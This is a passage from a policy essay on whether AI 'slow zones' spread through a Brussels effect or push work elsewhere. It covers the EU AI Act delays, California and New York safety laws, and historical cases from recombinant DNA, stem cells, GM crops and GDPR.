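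A launch date, by contrast, is easy to vary by region. A company can release the same model in America in March and in Europe in September, so a rule that only delays release in one place gives it no reason to wait elsewhere. A rule about how to train or test the model is more likely to benefit people elsewhere, since they will probably use the same model. The de facto Brussels effect is therefore more likely to spread safety measures than delays.

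Governments can copy the delay too. Siegmann and Anderljung expect some governments to copy European law because they think it is good, and others because they trade heavily with Europe or because a trade deal with the EU requires it. Copying also gets easier once companies comply with the European rules, since a similar law at home then costs them little.

### How work moves away

Leakage starts when a rule makes some kind of work slower or more expensive in one place. The people doing the work weigh the added delay or expense against the trouble of moving, and those who can move most easily leave first. The zone loses jobs and expertise, and other places may loosen their own rules to attract the work.

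AI developers can move abroad more easily than a hospital, which can't take its patients with it, but less easily than a small software team, which can move within weeks. Their researchers can move, and they can rent computing power in another country, but they can't easily move a data centre or replace their network of suppliers and investors.

A rule is also harder to escape by moving if it applies to selling a product rather than developing it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. A company that moved its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco would still have to comply unless it gave up its European customers. A cap on training runs in France would be easier to avoid. The company could train its model elsewhere and sell it in France, unless France also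 banned models trained abroad above the cap.

But rules on selling AI models don't cover models that companies use only in-house, like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. So these rules, which are the hardest to escape by moving, also do the least about loss of control.

Some leakage doesn't make a rule useless. Suppose a rule makes the work that stays 30% less dangerous, while the work that moves becomes 20% more dangerous because nobody supervises it. If a share m of the work moves, the total danger is

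0.7(1 − m) + 1.2m

times its old level. The rule reduces the total as long as less than 60% of the work moves. But this treats every project as equally dangerous. If most of the danger comes from one or two frontier projects, the departure of a single company could outweigh the improvement everywhere else.

### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The AI Act should be the best test of the Brussels effect, but the EU has postponed many of its most demanding rules. The amendments that postponed them, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table shows the main dates.

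| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses of AI |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| December 2026 | New bans, including on apps that make fake nude images |
| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

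One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's research service reports that the European Commission requested them in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still unfinished. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what the law required.

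Critics had also complained that the Act would hurt European companies. Raposo notes that the amendments were discussed as a way to cut burdens and protect competitiveness, but thinks they did not fix the real problem, overregulation of high-risk systems. But the same amendments also added new bans and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

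Siegmann and Anderljung expected the clearest de facto effect in high-risk products, which they thought would make up 5–15% of Europe's AI market. Their examples included medical devices and some systems for managing workers. Their forecast is hard to check because the postponement means companies don't have to meet the rules for these products yet.

The rules for general-purpose models offer some early evidence. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter asks makers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, including loss of control. If a company sells the same model worldwide, its assessment also covers the model Americans use. But several of these companies already had similar policies, so it is unclear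 how much the code changed.

Some companies have released AI products late in Europe or not at all. Google opened its Bard chatbot to EU users in July 2023, about four months after its American launch. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-reading models from European companies, though developers elsewhere could download them. These cases show that companies will keep separate launch dates when they see a reason to. They are weak evidence about the AI Act's effects, because the disputes were mainly about Europe's privacy and competition laws.

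A few governments have borrowed from the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the Act does for high-risk ones. Brazil's Senate passed a bill based on levels of risk in 2024, and Colorado passed its law on automated decisions the same year. But Canada's AI bill died in parliament in early 2025, and Colorado postponed its law.

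### California, New York and Washington

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the United States was unlikely to pass stricter AI laws than Europe, but suggested that California's rules might influence federal ones. California's rules have spread to another state first. California enacted SB 53, its safety-reporting law, in September 2025. Three months later, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53.

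Fear that work will move elsewhere can weaken a rule before anyone leaves. California had considered a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI warned that the bill could cause engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Newsom vetoed it, though he gave other reasons.

The law that did pass gives companies little reason to leave, because Alexander estimates that following it costs them very little. They would also still have to follow it if they moved away but kept doing business in California.

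The federal government is a bigger threat to these laws than work moving elsewhere. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also used it to threaten some states' broadband funding. Congress can override state laws, though an executive order can't repeal them.

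Supporters of a federal override say companies shouldn't have to follow fifty different sets of rules. Congress could solve that problem by applying California's rules to the whole country, or by cancelling the state laws and putting nothing in their place.

### Genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 many people in Cambridge feared that dangerous microbes might escape from a laboratory Harvard planned for recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. The city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on certain kinds of experiment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976). It later added another three months, as The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts.

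A board of residents then recommended letting the research continue under stricter rules than the federal government's. The city's 1977 ordinance banned the most hazardous class of experiments and created a committee to oversee the rest. Laboratories had to write safety manuals and train their staff.

Some research moved elsewhere at once. The historian Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that Harvard biologists had to borrow laboratory space at MIT, in New York or further away until their own laboratory was ready. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert, who feared delays under the city's rules, did important gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

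Yet Gilbert's own company, Biogen, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980. One of its executives explained that the battle over genetic engineering was over in Cambridge, while nobody knew what neighbouring towns would do. When Biogen approached the city, it turned out that Cambridge had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and the company helped to revive and revise them. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to an annual permit review because it didn't want to spend millions of dollars on a building the city could close a year later. The city agreed to an annual inspection instead.

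Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried places with no rules. In Somerville, 200 residents came to a meeting about its plans, and the city seemed ready to consider a complete ban. Boston wrote new rules in response to the company's arrival. The company moved to Cambridge in 1982.

Settled rules also made borrowing easier. Banks worried that public opposition could delay or stop a new laboratory, so they wanted proof that the city had approved it. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, later encouraged other towns to adopt rules like Cambridge's. By 2024, about 90 communities in the Boston area had rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

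Cambridge is the most encouraging case for supporters of slow zones, but it doesn't show that the rules created the industry. Biogen's American advisers thought it essential to be near MIT or Harvard, which in practice meant Cambridge. Biotechnology also flourished in California, where companies looked for places with looser rules. Genentech went to South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation, and Cetus put its laboratories in Emeryville instead of Berkeley.

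AI companies might similarly accept a strict licence if they knew its terms wouldn't change every year. They also like to be near universities, investors and one another. But Cambridge held up research for only about six months and then allowed most of it. Scientists also became less worried about recombinant DNA as they learned more, which made the rules easier for companies to live with. A slow zone for frontier AI might have to get stricter as the technology improved.

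A Harvard scientist admitted in 1976 that an escaped organism could endanger the whole world, not just Cambridge. No such disaster happened anywhere, so the case can't show whether a local rule would have helped.

### American limits on stem-cell funding

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them usually means destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new ones.

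Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured how Bush's policy affected American stem-cell research. They counted the papers that cited 16 important early stem-cell papers, separating American work from work done elsewhere. They made the same comparison for RNA interference, a breakthrough from the same period that the policy didn't affect, to estimate how stem-cell research would have developed without the policy. Because of this comparison, their evidence is the strongest among the cases here.

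American follow-up research fell by about 59% relative to foreign research in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 the gap averaged 29%, and by the end of that period it was too small to distinguish from zero.

The recovery came mainly from researchers at leading American universities and those with foreign partners. Harvard and others raised private money, although scientists who also had federal grants had to keep a separate laboratory for the forbidden cell lines. Several states promised funding too, but little of it arrived before the recovery began. The funding limits did more lasting harm to researchers at less prestigious universities.

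The study shows that America fell behind, but not how much of the lost research moved abroad. Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support for the field, but Furman and colleagues found no clear change in worldwide stem-cell research relative to RNA interference. Some of the missing American work may not have been done anywhere. They also tracked research that built on the early papers, so they could have missed a completely new approach.

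A limit on government funding would hardly slow frontier AI, because private companies pay for most of it. But the pattern of the recovery shows a risk in any partial restriction. The strongest researchers had the money and contacts to get round the rule, and the strongest AI developers are the ones a slow zone most needs to slow down.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops. It later resumed approvals, but with strict labelling rules and a slow process that many member states opposed. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, a type of maize, mostly in Spain.

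Europe's caution spread to some countries that wanted to sell food there. In 2002 Zambia refused genetically modified maize during a food shortage, partly because it feared losing European customers for its crops. Two years later the American company Monsanto shelved a genetically modified wheat after North American farmers worried that buyers in Europe and Japan would reject their harvests. Keeping two kinds of wheat apart from field to port would have been expensive, so the farmers had reason to grow only the kind that everyone would buy.

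But the United States, Brazil and Argentina kept growing modified soya and maize on a huge scale. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that Europe's delays had broken trade rules. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina because so many Europeans opposed the technology. Europe imports large amounts of modified soya to feed its animals.

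A slow zone for AI could end up in the same position, using systems from abroad while losing the ability to build its own. Its caution would be less likely to spread to AI companies elsewhere than Europe's was to spread to wheat farmers, because grain from different fields gets mixed up, whereas an AI company can easily give customers in different countries different versions of its software. Waiting might also be more dangerous, since a superintelligence built in California could threaten Europe more than crops growing in Iowa did.

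### Apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018 and covers any company that handles the personal data of people in the EU. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concluded that the law caused about a third of available apps to disappear and cut the arrival of new ones by 47%. Many of the missing new apps would probably have failed, but the number that became popular fell almost as much. The paper estimated that the law would reduce the value users get from apps by 32% in the long run.

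Of 650 German app developers surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The apps that remained collected less personal information, although this trend had started before the law.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google was removing old and poor-quality apps from its store at about the same time. More than 116,000 disappeared in one day, over a month before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop. Europe accounted for less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had driven out a third of the store's apps.

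The Oxford researchers accept that the law may have made some apps unviable, and the survey supports that. But their objection makes the one-third estimate hard to trust, and Janßen and colleagues themselves note that the law's worldwide reach left few unaffected apps for comparison.

If the law did remove many apps, this was neither a normal Brussels effect nor leakage, because some developers withdrew their apps instead of improving them, and they couldn't avoid the law by moving. Small developers are the most likely to withdraw, because legal advice costs them a larger share of their income. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model is unlikely to abandon it because of paperwork. Broad AI rules might therefore drive out smaller firms with less dangerous products while the frontier companies remain. California and New York reduce this problem by applying their laws only to the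 largest developers.

### Which zones others copy and which ones empty

Other places are most likely to copy a rule if it applies to sales in a large market, changes the product itself and costs little compared with the revenue at stake. Safety tests, incident reports and published safety policies fit this description, and they slow AI only a little. Rules that would slow AI a lot spread less easily, because they give companies more reason to keep a separate version, launch later or leave the market.

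Slow zones for using AI in hospitals, schools or police forces are unlikely to drive work away, because the patients, pupils and police will stay. But these zones may get new products later and have fewer to choose from, as sometimes happens in Europe.

A limit on frontier development is much easier to escape, especially in a small country. A developer there could gain customers, investors and computing power by moving to a larger one. A single company that slows down is in an even weaker position, because its researchers can join a nearby competitor.

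The United States would be harder for AI companies to leave than anywhere else. It has far more AI computing power than China, and it restricts exports of the best chips. A company that moved abroad to escape an American limit would need the American government's permission to take those chips with it or buy more. American companies already use data centres in other countries, so the government would have to apply the limit there too, and do so before the companies had moved too much computing power out of its reach.
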